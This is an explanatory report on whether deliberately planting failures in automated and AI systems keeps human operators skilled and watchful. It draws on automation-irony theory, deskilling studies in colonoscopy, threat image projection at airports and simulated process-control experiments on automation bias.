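# Deliberately injected AI failures as training for human operators: the case for and against

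## What injected failures are and the problem they are meant to solve

An injected failure is a fault, wrong output or false target that someone deliberately puts into a system to see or shape how people respond. For example, airports add pictures of weapons to the X-ray images of real luggage, and flight instructors make an autopilot fail in a simulator. People who supervise reliable automation see few failures, so they get little practice at noticing them, checking for them or taking over after them. Occasional injected failures are meant to provide that practice, but they might also teach people to distrust a good system, or cause harm when someone misses the planted fault.

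Suppose a doctor uses an AI system to draft replies to patients' messages, and she reads and approves forty drafts a day. One draft in four hundred contains an error that could hurt someone, so she meets a dangerous one about every two working weeks. For nearly all the drafts in between, reading faster saves her time and does no harm. After a year, she has written very few replies from scratch. Her clinic could occasionally plant a wrong dose in a draft, block the message if she approves it, and then tell her what she missed. Blocking the message is an example of containment, the arrangements that stop an injected failure from having real consequences. Whether the planted errors would help her depends on how the year of approving drafts has affected her, and there are several possibilities.

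### Bainbridge's argument

The classic account of the problem is Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which covers chemical plants, power stations and flight decks. Bainbridge argued that designers who think of operators as unreliable automate as much as possible. This leaves operators with the tasks designers could not work out how to automate, mostly watching the machinery and taking over when it fails.

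Taking over requires manual skill. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with few adjustments, and the output settles smoothly, while a novice repeatedly overshoots and corrects. This skill fades without use, so an operator who has spent years only watching may perform like a novice when he takes over. He then cannot easily tell whether an odd reading comes from the plant or from his own clumsy correction. He also takes over only when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

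An operator who takes over when automation fails also needs enough knowledge to work out what the fault is. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge mentioned a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would never acquire. Some of the necessary knowledge lasts only hours. Manual operators used to arrive in the control room fifteen to thirty minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator summoned by an alarm has no time to do this.

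Operators also struggle to monitor automated systems. Vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where almost nothing happens. Alarms help, but then someone has to notice when the alarm system fails. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the greatest spending on operator training.

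She suggested a short spell of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that is impossible. She also considered making the computer fail more often, the remedy this report examines, but rejected it because she thought the operator would stop trusting the computer. Her evidence was thin, consisting of a study Ephrath had presented verbally at a 1980 conference, in which a system performed worse with computer aid because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work. As she describes it, the study involved no planted failures, so it illustrates how distrust can harm performance but doesn't show whether planted failures cause distrust.

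*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, programs that work through long tasks with little direction. It is a position paper that gathers other people's findings. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems in control rooms to fail obviously, but a language model's errors tend to appear in fluent prose. The paper cites research in which users took fluency, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy.

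### Four abilities and three ways to lose them

"Keeping skills sharp" covers four different abilities. The first is noticing a sign of failure, such as an alarm or a garbled draft. The second is checking output when there is no sign of a problem, as when the doctor compares the dose in a well-written draft with the patient's chart. The third is doing the task by hand, which for her means writing the reply herself. The fourth is responding to a failure that takes her by surprise. If a pharmacist calls to report three wrong doses since breakfast, she must find out how far the problem extends, stop the system and reach the affected patients, all with a full waiting room outside.

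Controlling a system and detecting its failures are connected skills. *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (Strauch, 2017) cites an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people who controlled a system by hand detected its failures better than people who monitored an automatic controller. But training one skill does not automatically train another. In research cited by Bainbridge, learning to recognise a fault did not teach people what to do about it. Simple pictures of a control panel were enough to teach some kinds of fault detection, but people needed a moving simulator to learn to detect faults that show up as changes over time, and a realistic simulator to learn fast, accurate reactions.

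Skill decay, one of three terms for how these abilities fail, is the loss of an ability through lack of use. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, describes accountants who had worked with an automated system for more than a decade and, when it was taken away, had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. According to *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (2026), professionals can be unaware of how far their skills have slipped and often play down the loss, so asking them is a poor way to measure it.

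Complacency means checking an automated system less than its actual chance of error warrants. Users who stop paying close attention to an AI agent's repeated permission requests are complacent if the agent still errs often enough to matter. With a safer agent, the same habit could be sensible.

Automation bias means letting automated advice replace one's own search for information. If a doctor approves an AI-written draft with the wrong dose while the correct one is open on her other screen, she makes a commission error by following wrong advice. If the draft leaves out a worrying blood test and she never looks for one, she makes an omission error by missing what the system did not flag. Neither error comes from forgetting medical knowledge, so a refresher course in pharmacology would do little for her.

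### Does working with AI erode skill?

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in only one study. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres where doctors examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks suspected polyps on the screen, and from then on the date of an examination determined whether the AI was on or off. The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with unaided examinations from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the AI was introduced and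 in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. This is a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and an association with AI exposure remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

This was an observational study, and a change in the patients could explain the fall in the doctors' unaided detection rate. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed capacity. The centres then took more people off the waiting list, and examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. A healthier group of patients is a plausible explanation because it would have lowered detection both with and without AI, and even with the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, below their old unaided rate. Budzyń and colleagues respond that the later group included more men, who have more adenomas. It was also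 slightly younger, which would tend to lower the detection rate.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports another criticism from the published correspondence, that neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the number of advanced ones fell significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This seems to me the weaker criticism.

Adenomas per examination fell by about a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43. The headline rate fell by the same proportion, and the drop in adenomas per examination narrowly missed statistical significance. Advanced adenomas held steady, but they are so rare that the data can't rule out a fall of almost half.

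Even if the fall was real, lack of use is an unlikely explanation. The doctors kept doing unaided colonoscopies throughout, 795 in the first period and 648 in the second. They averaged more than 27 years of experience, and it would be strange for them to lose a skill within three months while still using it on nearly half their patients. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused without the AI. If so, their effort changed, and more practice might not fix that.

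A larger study has since found no loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while it was in use, and after it was removed. They planned the comparison in advance and measured the share of colonoscopies that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Among the six experienced doctors, the share went from 28.3% to 26.7% with AI and 27.2% after it. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% after it. After adjustment for differences between patients, that final share was no change from the first. The study's weaknesses are that the order of the phases was not randomised and that the measure depends on doctors' estimates of polyp size, without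 laboratory confirmation.

The two results may both be right. When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. The Norwegian doctors could also have regained any lost skill through the unaided examinations in the last phase. Or perhaps these experienced doctors never relied on the AI, since they found no more polyps with it than without it.

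Randomised experiments show that unaided performance can drop very quickly after people use AI. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave online participants fraction problems, let half of them use an AI assistant, and then removed it without warning. In the better controlled of their two fraction experiments, people who lost the assistant solved 71% of the final problems, against 77% for people who never had it. On reading comprehension the figures were 76% and 89%. The sessions lasted only 10 to 15 minutes, which is too short for arithmetic skills to decay, so reduced effort and missed practice are likelier causes. However, *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) mentions an experiment by Karny and colleagues that detected no later loss.

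Newcomers may be at greater risk than veterans. Lenharo describes a randomised trial at the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a coding task and then took a quiz on it. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others, and did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors. They had failed to acquire a skill rather than lost one, as Bainbridge feared would happen to later generations of operators.

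A better test of skill decay is feasible. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes giving teams a checking tool in random order and testing everyone at intervals without it. This would separate lost skill from changes in effort, caseload or other conditions over time. The test would need many cases. By the paper's estimate, a single test with 100 faulty and 100 clean items is too imprecise to detect the decline in its example, so a clinic that plants two wrong doses a month would learn very little about any one doctor.

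### Kinds of injected failure

Designers can inject failures in a simulator or during live work. In a simulator they can stage a disaster without hurting anyone, but operators there expect trouble. Failures injected during live work show how operators behave on an ordinary day, but designers have to contain those failures so they don't cause real harm.

The designer also decides how much to tell operators. An announced failure lets them rehearse a response, while a covert one tests whether they notice it at all. An organisation can also tell operators that tests happen without saying when.

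Injected failures can either break the automation or add a false target. Threat image projection, the airport software that inserts stored images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, adds something to find and leaves the machinery working normally. A reliance drill deliberately worsens an AI system's advice to test whether its user notices. A canary is a known error planted in the AI's output to check whether the reviewer catches it, as with the doctor's planted dose. Bainbridge's objection applies only to making the automation look worse. She treated artificially raising the number of events to detect as a separate and frequent suggestion, and did not object to it on grounds of trust.

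Open withdrawal is a different method, in which the automation is switched off with the operator's knowledge so they do the task unaided, as in Bainbridge's period of hands-on control each shift. It gives practice at the task but includes no hidden fault to discover.

The case for injected failures therefore rests on a different factual question for each ability:

- Noticing a failure: do people who meet more failures catch a larger share of the real ones, or do they just raise more alarms, false ones included? Does any gain last once the injections stop?
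- Checking output that looks normal: do planted errors lead people to verify the things that actually go wrong, or do they make people suspicious of good advice as well?
- Doing the task by hand: does an injected failure give any practice that open withdrawal would not give more simply?
- Responding under surprise: does rehearsing the faults that an instructor thought of help with a fault that nobody foresaw? Bainbridge pointed out that no simulator can reproduce an unknown fault, and advised teaching general strategies instead of specific responses.

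## Inserted targets and the detection of rare events

About three or four of every thousand women screened for breast cancer in North America have it, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, and airport screeners almost never see a real bomb. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are this rare. Airports insert pictures of weapons into baggage scans partly to counter this, so baggage screening is a good test of whether injected failures improve detection or only produce more alarms.

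### The prevalence effect

Psychologists call the tendency to miss rare targets the prevalence effect. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs on a noisy background. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cutting the share of images with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) review later experiments in which a change in prevalence alone raised miss rates from 10% to 30 or 40%.

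When targets are rare, people look at fewer objects in each image and decide sooner that no target is there, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. They also adjust to how often each target appears. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

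Experience gives little protection against missing rare targets. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professional searchers in how much rarity affected them. But *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses at low prevalence, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy and people made few errors of any kind. In some experiments, people miss rare targets because they habitually press the "nothing here" key, and they can correct this mistake if given the chance. In harder searches, including searches of luggage X-rays, people still miss targets more often when they are rare, even if they can correct themselves.

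Trying harder does not seem to help much. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, written by a researcher in the field, argues that people have little voluntary control over how they search, so a radiologist cannot cancel the effect by reminding herself that cancer is important. In 2007 Wolfe and several colleagues published seven attempts to reduce the effect, such as forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only one of the seven raised detection of rare targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

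The successful method was a short burst of frequent targets. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), people searched a long series of images for knives and guns, which appeared rarely, and received no feedback. Halfway through, they completed a block in which half the images contained a weapon. After each answer in this block, the screen circled any weapon and showed whether they had found it. People then caught more of the rare weapons in the ordinary images, although the block had shown them different knives and guns. They also raised more false alarms.

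Caruso and colleagues report that, at least within the experiment, people remained more willing to report a target after the burst ended and the images were mostly harmless again. *How one block of trials influences the next* found that prevalence and feedback in one set of skin lesion images affected decisions about the next set. Neither result shows how often an airport would have to repeat the treatment.

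### What an ideal screener would do

Since the burst raised both hits and false alarms, it may not have made anyone better at recognising weapons. Signal detection theory distinguishes sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell targets from harmless cases, from the criterion, which is how much evidence the person demands before reporting a target. Bags with weapons usually arouse more suspicion in a screener than harmless bags do, but not always, because a hairdryer can resemble a gun and a gun seen end-on may be hard to recognise. If the screener lowers the level of suspicion at which she calls for a search, her hit rate and false alarm rate both go up, even though she is no better at telling guns from hairdryers.

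The best criterion depends on how common targets are and on what each kind of mistake costs. An ideal observer, a hypothetical screener who keeps the total cost of mistakes as low as possible, reports a threat whenever the evidence exceeds this threshold:

likelihood ratio = ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Here p is the prevalence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the bag holds a threat than if it does not. When targets are rare, (1 − p)/p is large, so the ideal observer needs stronger evidence.

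Suppose that one bag in a thousand holds a threat, and that missing it is 100 times as bad as a needless search. The threshold is then 999 × 1/100, or about 10. In the simplest version of the theory, suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for harmless and dangerous bags. If the two peaks lie two standard deviations apart (a sensitivity, written d′, of 2), an ideal observer with this threshold catches 44% of the threats and searches 1.6% of the harmless bags.

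Now the airport inserts fake threats into another 2% of images, raising the prevalence to 2.1%. If the ideal observer gives fake and real threats equal weight, the threshold falls to about 0.47. The table shows the results for 100,000 bags, 100 of which hold a real threat.

| | No inserted threats | Inserted threats |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| Threshold (likelihood ratio) | 10 | 0.47 |
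| Hit rate | 44% | 92% |
| False alarm rate | 1.6% | 27% |
| Real threats missed | 56 | 8 |
| Harmless bags searched | about 1,600 | about 26,800 |

The whole gain comes from the change in criterion, since d′ is 2 in both columns. The airport finds 48 more threats but carries out some 25,000 more searches, or about 530 for each extra threat. That is too many if a miss is only 100 times as bad as a search, as the example assumes. Inserting threats therefore makes sense if screeners demand too much evidence given what is at stake. That is easy to believe for a bomb on an aircraft, since most people would accept far more than 530 searches to find one, but it would be absurd for a spelling mistake in a letter.

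People move their criterion in the same direction as the ideal observer but not as far, so an airport that inserts fakes into 2% of its images should expect a smaller gain and fewer extra searches than the table shows. People also seem to respond more to how often they see a target than to what it is worth. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that prevalence affected people's searching more than reward did when the two conflicted. This is an argument for inserting targets instead of paying bonuses for finding them.

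Assuming bell curves of equal width makes the method look more effective than it is. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, explains that in X-ray screening, suspicion varies more among bags with threats than among harmless ones. In several studies, the spread for harmless bags was about 0.6 times the spread for bags with threats. If a screener with curves like these starts from the same 44% hit rate and 1.6% false alarm rate, and her false alarm rate again rises to 27%, her hit rate reaches only about 78%. Her d′ would drop from 2 to 1.4, suggesting that she had become worse at recognising threats when she had only moved her criterion. Buser recommends a measure called d<sub>a</sub>, which allows for the unequal spread.

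### Whether extra targets also improve the search

Most of the evidence indicates that rarity raises people's criterion, the amount of evidence they require before reporting a target. Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that the criterion rose by 1.8 standard deviations on average when targets were rare (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.1), while sensitivity showed no reliable change. The size of the shift is less certain than the interval suggests, because smaller studies reported larger effects, a common sign of publication bias, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had enough data to include. Hardly any of the experiments used targets as rare as those in real screening.

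Becker and colleagues had students at Michigan State University search for a letter T among L-shapes. One ordinary image in ten held a T. The researchers scattered 50 extra images among 250 ordinary ones, each extra image containing a T and followed by feedback. The students found more of the Ts in the ordinary images, and false alarms stayed at around 1 or 2%. A shift in criterion does not fully explain this result.

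In a second experiment, the students looked for both T and O. When all the extra images showed one of the letters, the students became better at finding that letter but no better at finding the other. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that the students looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often in the extra images, which may explain the difference. The share of targets they never looked at fell from 17.8% to 12.5%, but when they did look at a target, they failed to recognise it about as often as before.

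Becker and colleagues take the steady false alarm rate as a sign that the students had become better at telling targets from distractors. This is weak evidence, because the students hardly ever raised false alarms. In the fourth experiment, the extra images lifted the hit rate from 68.7% to 74.4%. If the students had achieved this merely by lowering their criterion, a false alarm rate of 1% would have risen to about 1.5% under the equal-width model, and the experiment could easily have missed that rise. The eye movements are more convincing, because a person who only demands less evidence has no reason to look in different places first.

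Learning where to look has an advantage over a change of criterion as a result of training, because people can find more targets without searching more innocent bags. The drawback is that they learn where to look for the targets they have been shown, so inserting guns may not help them detect a bomb that looks unlike anything in the airport's collection. The results for knives and guns in the earlier burst experiment suggest that the benefit extends to new examples of a familiar kind. Becker and colleagues leave open whether training with a varied set of weapons could make people better at spotting weapons in general.

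The fourth experiment also tested whether feedback mattered. The extra images helped even when nothing distinguished them from ordinary ones, so the benefit seems to come mainly from seeing more targets. However, the students did not improve on the letter that appeared in only a fifth of the extra images unless they received feedback.

### How threat image projection works

The psychologist Donald Broadbent raised the idea of artificial targets for radar monitors and inspectors in 1964, long before the airport software. Vigilance research in that period mostly used brief signals that a person could miss by looking away for a moment. An X-ray image stays on the screen until the screener moves on, so the decision to stop looking matters more than a lapse of attention. This may be why the screeners Buser tested in a laboratory kept up their performance for an hour, twice the limit Bainbridge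 took from the vigilance experiments. In a four-month field study, Buser found that screeners' hit rate fell over time only when they worked through many images per minute.

Threat image projection (TIP) uses a library of X-ray pictures of weapons. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) describes the system at one European airport. Each of its two libraries held about 1,000 pictures, with four pictures of each object from different angles. About 60 to 65% of the pictures showed bombs, and the rest showed guns, knives and other prohibited items. The airport replaced at least a tenth of the pictures each year.

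Airports typically insert a picture of a threat into 1 to 4% of bag images, and this one did so in 2.9%. The software picks a threat and a position at random and blends the threat into the image of a real passenger's bag. Screeners know that the system exists but not when it will insert a threat. If a screener suspects something, she presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was fake. If it was, she has to examine the bag again without the inserted picture, because the bag might also hold a real threat, such as a knife. If it was not, a colleague searches the bag by hand or tests it for traces of explosive. The system also notifies her when she misses a fake.

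The system records each fake as a hit or a miss, and the airport uses these records to calculate each screener's hit rate, often every six months. The European Union requires extra training for screeners who fall below a set level, and some airports also reward or penalise staff according to their scores.

TIP raises the frequency of threats from almost nothing to 2.9%, which may make a large difference if screeners respond to the overall frequency of weapons. If they respond to each kind of object separately, most of the library is still extremely rare. Bombs, which fill most of the library, appear in nearly 2% of bags, guns in 0.3 to 0.4%, and any one object in about one bag in 8,600. Even the overall rate is within the range at which people in experiments still miss a lot of targets, since most of the low-prevalence conditions that Caruso and colleagues reviewed had targets in 2 to 5%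 of images.

### What a TIP score measures

A screener's hit rate is only useful if it would be similar on a different set of images. Reliability measures this. It is the share of the variation between screeners' scores that reflects real differences between them. Buser and colleagues estimated it from 1,199,838 inserted images shown to 728 screeners over four years. They split each screener's images into two sets and compared the scores, repeating this 10,000 times with different splits. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups, although 30% of the variation is still due to chance.

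Decisions about individuals need more reliable measurement, which takes many more test items. If a test has reliability r₁, a test k times as long has reliability kr₁ / (1 + (k − 1)r₁). In the first half-year of the data, 93 images were enough for a reliability of 0.7, and by this formula it takes almost four times as many to reach 0.9. Buser and colleagues put the number at 357, slightly more than the average screener saw in six months. An airport can insert that many because its software inserts images all day, unlike a clinic that plants two wrong doses a month.

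Reliability fell over the four years, and by the last half-year it took 189 images to reach a reliability of 0.7. The average hit rate had climbed past 90%, which left little room for differences between screeners. Screeners may have become more skilled or learned to recognise the pictures, which they saw repeatedly, or the airport may have hired better screeners. The data are consistent with all three explanations, so the rising hit rate is poor evidence that TIP trained the screeners.

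The hit rate also does not separate sensitivity from criterion, so a screener who rejected every bag would have a perfect TIP score. The system at this airport could not calculate a false alarm rate, because screeners also reject bags for ordinary reasons such as large bottles of liquid. Some airports use a version of TIP that can count false alarms because it displays a complete image of a prepared bag, with or without a weapon. That version only works where the screener cannot see the real bag, as with hold luggage.

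Screeners have also reported that some TIP images look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images from an airport and judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a bomb passing through the solid heel of a shoe or a gun lying on top of a small purse. The proportion was 65% for images in which the software had added the weapon to loose items in a tray, and 8% for those in which the weapon was added to a bag.

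If screeners catch fakes by spotting these flaws, their scores mean little. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) tested this by showing the same 600 images to 83 other screeners, who saw some of them with the threat and some without it. Threats at an odd angle to everything around them were easier to find, but threats that seemed to pass through other objects were not. The paper estimated that without the badly angled threats, the airport's miss rate on TIP images would rise from 11.7% to 12.8%. That estimate depends on a statistical model of how the features of an image affect one another, but even if the true increase were several times larger, screeners would still be catching most of the fakes by recognising the weapon.

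Easy bags are a bigger problem. When Riz à Porta and colleagues left out images of uncluttered bags, the detection rate fell by about 10 percentage points. TIP chooses bags at random, but somebody smuggling a bomb would probably choose a cluttered one. A screener who catches 90% of the fakes will therefore probably catch a smaller share of the real threats.

Covert tests are more realistic. The airport sends someone through the checkpoint with a real prohibited object and records whether the screener finds it. Buser and colleagues compared the results of 1,184 covert tests with the screeners' TIP scores. The screeners found 79% of the objects, and those with better TIP scores did better. For an average screener, a TIP score one standard deviation higher was associated with a detection rate of roughly 85% instead of 79%. How well the tester had hidden the object mattered more than the screener's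 TIP score. An earlier study by other researchers had found a moderate correlation between TIP scores and covert test results in one set of data and none in another.

TIP scores therefore measure something about the ability to find real weapons. But Buser and colleagues compared screeners with one another, and a good screener will probably do well on both TIP and covert tests whether or not TIP has taught her anything. They also averaged each screener's TIP results from the six months before and the six months after a covert test, so the scores did not strictly predict the result of that test.

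### Whether TIP helps screeners find real threats

No controlled field study appears to have shown that threat image projection (TIP) improves detection. The nearest evidence is a comparison of airports by Catchpole and colleagues, which Becker and colleagues summarise. Detection rates rose at airports that adopted TIP compared with those that did not, and screeners reported that the system made the work more engaging. This is encouraging, but airports that install new software may also hire and train more carefully. Becker and colleagues add that data on TIP performance are classified, so airports or governments may have better, unpublished evidence.

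In medicine, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting catch trials, which are cases with a known answer, did not improve sensitivity over double screening, in which two people examine every image. Catch trials may still be useful, because double screening is a demanding standard and would be expensive at an airport. But the result suggests that they may add little where a second reader is affordable.

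TIP could do some harm. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who meet threats only through TIP may assume that a bag is safe once the system shows that it has not inserted anything, which is when a suspicious object is most likely to be real. They recommend frequent covert tests partly to remind screeners that a weapon can be physically present. Feedback may do subtler harm. In the studies reviewed by Caruso and colleagues, people became more reluctant to report rare targets when they learned after every image whether they had been right, presumably because nearly every message confirmed that there had been nothing to find. A screener who clears a bag and hears nothing from TIP gets similar feedback, but nobody seems to have tested whether this affects screeners.

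A large airport could run a fair test by randomly assigning screeners to see fakes in 1% or 4% of bags for several months, then comparing how many real objects they find in covert tests and how many innocent bags they send for searching. The search counts would show whether any gain came from a lower criterion, and covert tests with objects unlike those in the library would show whether it extended to unfamiliar threats. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 79% to 85%, the airport would need about 640 covert tests in each group. Buser and colleagues' airport took four years to accumulate nearly that many in total, so several airports would probably have to share the work.

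## How experiencing failures changes checking and trust

Unlike an airport screener, who has to look at every bag, a person who receives automated advice can accept it without looking at anything else. Planted errors might lead such people to check more often by showing them that the advice can be wrong. Experiments with a simulated control room partly support this idea. People learned to check for the kind of error they had met, but most still accepted errors of another kind.

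### Why a single failure might change behaviour

Checking takes time, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how often the advice is wrong. Let r be the share of advice that is wrong, c the cost of a check, and L the loss from acting on wrong advice. If a check always exposes the error, checking pays when

r × L > c

Suppose a doctor who approves AI-written drafts needs one minute to compare each draft with the patient's chart, and one draft in 400 is dangerous. She then spends 400 minutes, or nearly seven hours, for each dangerous draft she catches. Most patients would consider that time well spent. But if she believes that only one draft in 10,000 is dangerous, she will expect to spend 167 hours for each one, and she may decide to read quickly instead. A few planted errors would raise her estimate towards the true rate.

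If an operator's estimate of the AI's error rate is already right, planted errors distort it. An operator at a clinic might approve about 800 drafts a month, two of them dangerous. If the clinic plants two more, the error rate she sees doubles from one in 400 to one in 200. The planted errors might still help if she checks too little for some other reason, such as tiredness.

Ordinary work does little to correct a careless user. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe two feedback loops. In one, correct advice raises the user's trust, so she checks less, and when nothing bad happens she checks even less. In the other, a failure lowers her trust and she checks more. The second loop depends on her finding out about failures, but a user who has stopped checking may never learn of many of them, and so count wrong advice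 as right. An injected failure avoids this problem if someone tells her about it afterwards.

One failure should change an operator's trust more than one success does. Suppose she has seen one error in 50 pieces of advice and estimates the error rate at 2%. Another correct answer makes it one in 51, which is still about 2%, while another error makes it two in 51, or nearly 4%. If she keeps counting this way, she then needs 49 correct answers in a row to get back to 2%. In general she needs 1/r − 1 correct answers, where r is her estimate before the failure, so trust in a very reliable system should take longer to recover. A person whose trust drops sharply after one error may therefore be reasoning well.

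### The simulated life-support system

Much of the evidence comes from Dietrich Manzey's group at the Berlin Institute of Technology. Their volunteers, all engineering students, look after a simulated spacecraft cabin. A program called AutoCAMS keeps the oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide and temperature within limits until a part such as a valve or sensor breaks. An automated aid then raises an alarm, diagnoses the fault and, in most versions, lists the steps for dealing with it. The student sends a repair order, which takes a minute to work. If the diagnosis was wrong, the repair fails and the student has to keep the cabin stable by hand. Throughout, the student must also log the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appears.

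The students spend about four hours learning to find faults by hand before they use the aid, so they know how to check it. The screen hides the tank levels, gas flows and graphs. Students click to see a reading for ten seconds, and the computer logs each click. The researchers worked out which readings a person needs to verify each diagnosis, usually two to four, and measured checking as the share of those readings that the student opened before ordering a repair.

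An aid can also fail by raising no alarm. To measure how much students relied on the alarm, the researchers counted how many readings per minute the students opened in the two minutes before a fault, when the aid was reporting no problem.

### What students learned from failures in training

In an early experiment with 24 students, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008, *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*) exposed some students to wrong diagnoses during training and told the others only that the diagnostic aid could make mistakes. Those who had met wrong diagnoses later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. About a fifth of the students still followed a wrong diagnosis at the end. Experiencing wrong diagnoses did not make students look at the system more often while the aid was showing no alarm. Because that finding came from an exploratory analysis, the researchers ran a second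 experiment in which the aid missed faults during training instead of misdiagnosing them.

The experimenters warned all 24 students in the second experiment that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check the system. During an hour of training, the cabin developed ten faults. The aid caught all ten for one group but missed two for the other. So that nobody overlooked the misses, the students recorded every fault, and the experimenter told them every 20 minutes how well they had done. The students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

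The results cover 23 students, because one did not follow the instructions. While the aid was reporting no problem, students who had experienced its misses opened 19 readings a minute, compared with 14 for those who had only been warned. When the aid missed the tenth fault, two of 11 students (18%) in the first group failed to notice before the cabin reached an extremely critical state, compared with eight of ten (80%) in the second. The percentages are very rough because the groups are so small, but so large a gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

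The gap had vanished by the next miss, which 18% of the first group and 22% of the second failed to notice. The second group seems to have learned as much from one failure during the test as the first group had learned from the failures in training. The training therefore helped only with the first failure. That could be well worth an hour of training in a power station, because the first failure may be the one that causes damage.

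The experiment doesn't show that experience teaches better than words, because the experimenters' warning contained no figure. Students who saw the aid miss two faults in ten had reason to expect a miss rate of around 20%, while those who saw it catch ten in a row had reason to expect a much lower rate. A fairer comparison group would have been told that the aid misses about one fault in five. If that group checked as much as the students who saw the misses, a sentence in the manual could replace the injected failures.

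### People learn the kind of failure they meet

Training with an aid that missed faults did not improve how the students handled its diagnoses. Both groups opened about 60% of the relevant readings before accepting a diagnosis, and 17 of the 23 students followed the aid's wrong diagnosis at the end. That diagnosis came right after the thirteenth fault, which the aid had missed. Roughly four in five students had noticed that miss for themselves.

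The students who rejected the wrong diagnosis had checked more carefully from the start, opening 89% of the relevant readings over the first nine faults, compared with 49% among those who followed it. Missing a fault and accepting a wrong diagnosis seem to be separate weaknesses, since students who made one mistake were no more likely to make the other.

Another experiment, with 45 people and a similar simulation, tested whether the effects of such training last. Each person trained for three and a half hours with an aid that either worked perfectly, missed faults, or misdiagnosed them. A week later, they all spent three hours with an aid that failed in both ways. People who had trained on missed faults were very prone to accepting a wrong diagnosis. Across the experiment, wrong diagnoses led to many more errors than missed faults did.

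This kind of learning can be sensible, because how often an aid misses a fault is separate from how often it names the wrong one. In the training that Bahner and colleagues designed, every diagnosis the aid gave was correct, so a student could reasonably conclude that the aid sometimes misses a fault but is always right about the ones it finds. Bahner and colleagues consider this distinction desirable, but they also cite an older process-control experiment by Muir and Moray in which distrust spread from one function of a system to another.

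Because this learning is narrow, a doctor whose clinic plants wrong doses may check doses more closely without losing faith in everything else the AI writes. But she may be no more likely to notice when a draft leaves out a worrying blood test. Similarly, students in the letter searches described earlier got better only at finding the letter that the extra images had shown them.

Bahner and colleagues recommend that training include failures of every function. This is easy for an aid that only raises alarms and names faults, but nobody can list in advance every error that an AI that writes letters could make. It can confuse two patients, invent an appointment or give correct advice for the wrong illness. Training on a wide mix of errors might produce a more general habit of checking, but these experiments did not test that, since each group encountered at most one kind of failure in training.

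### Looking without seeing

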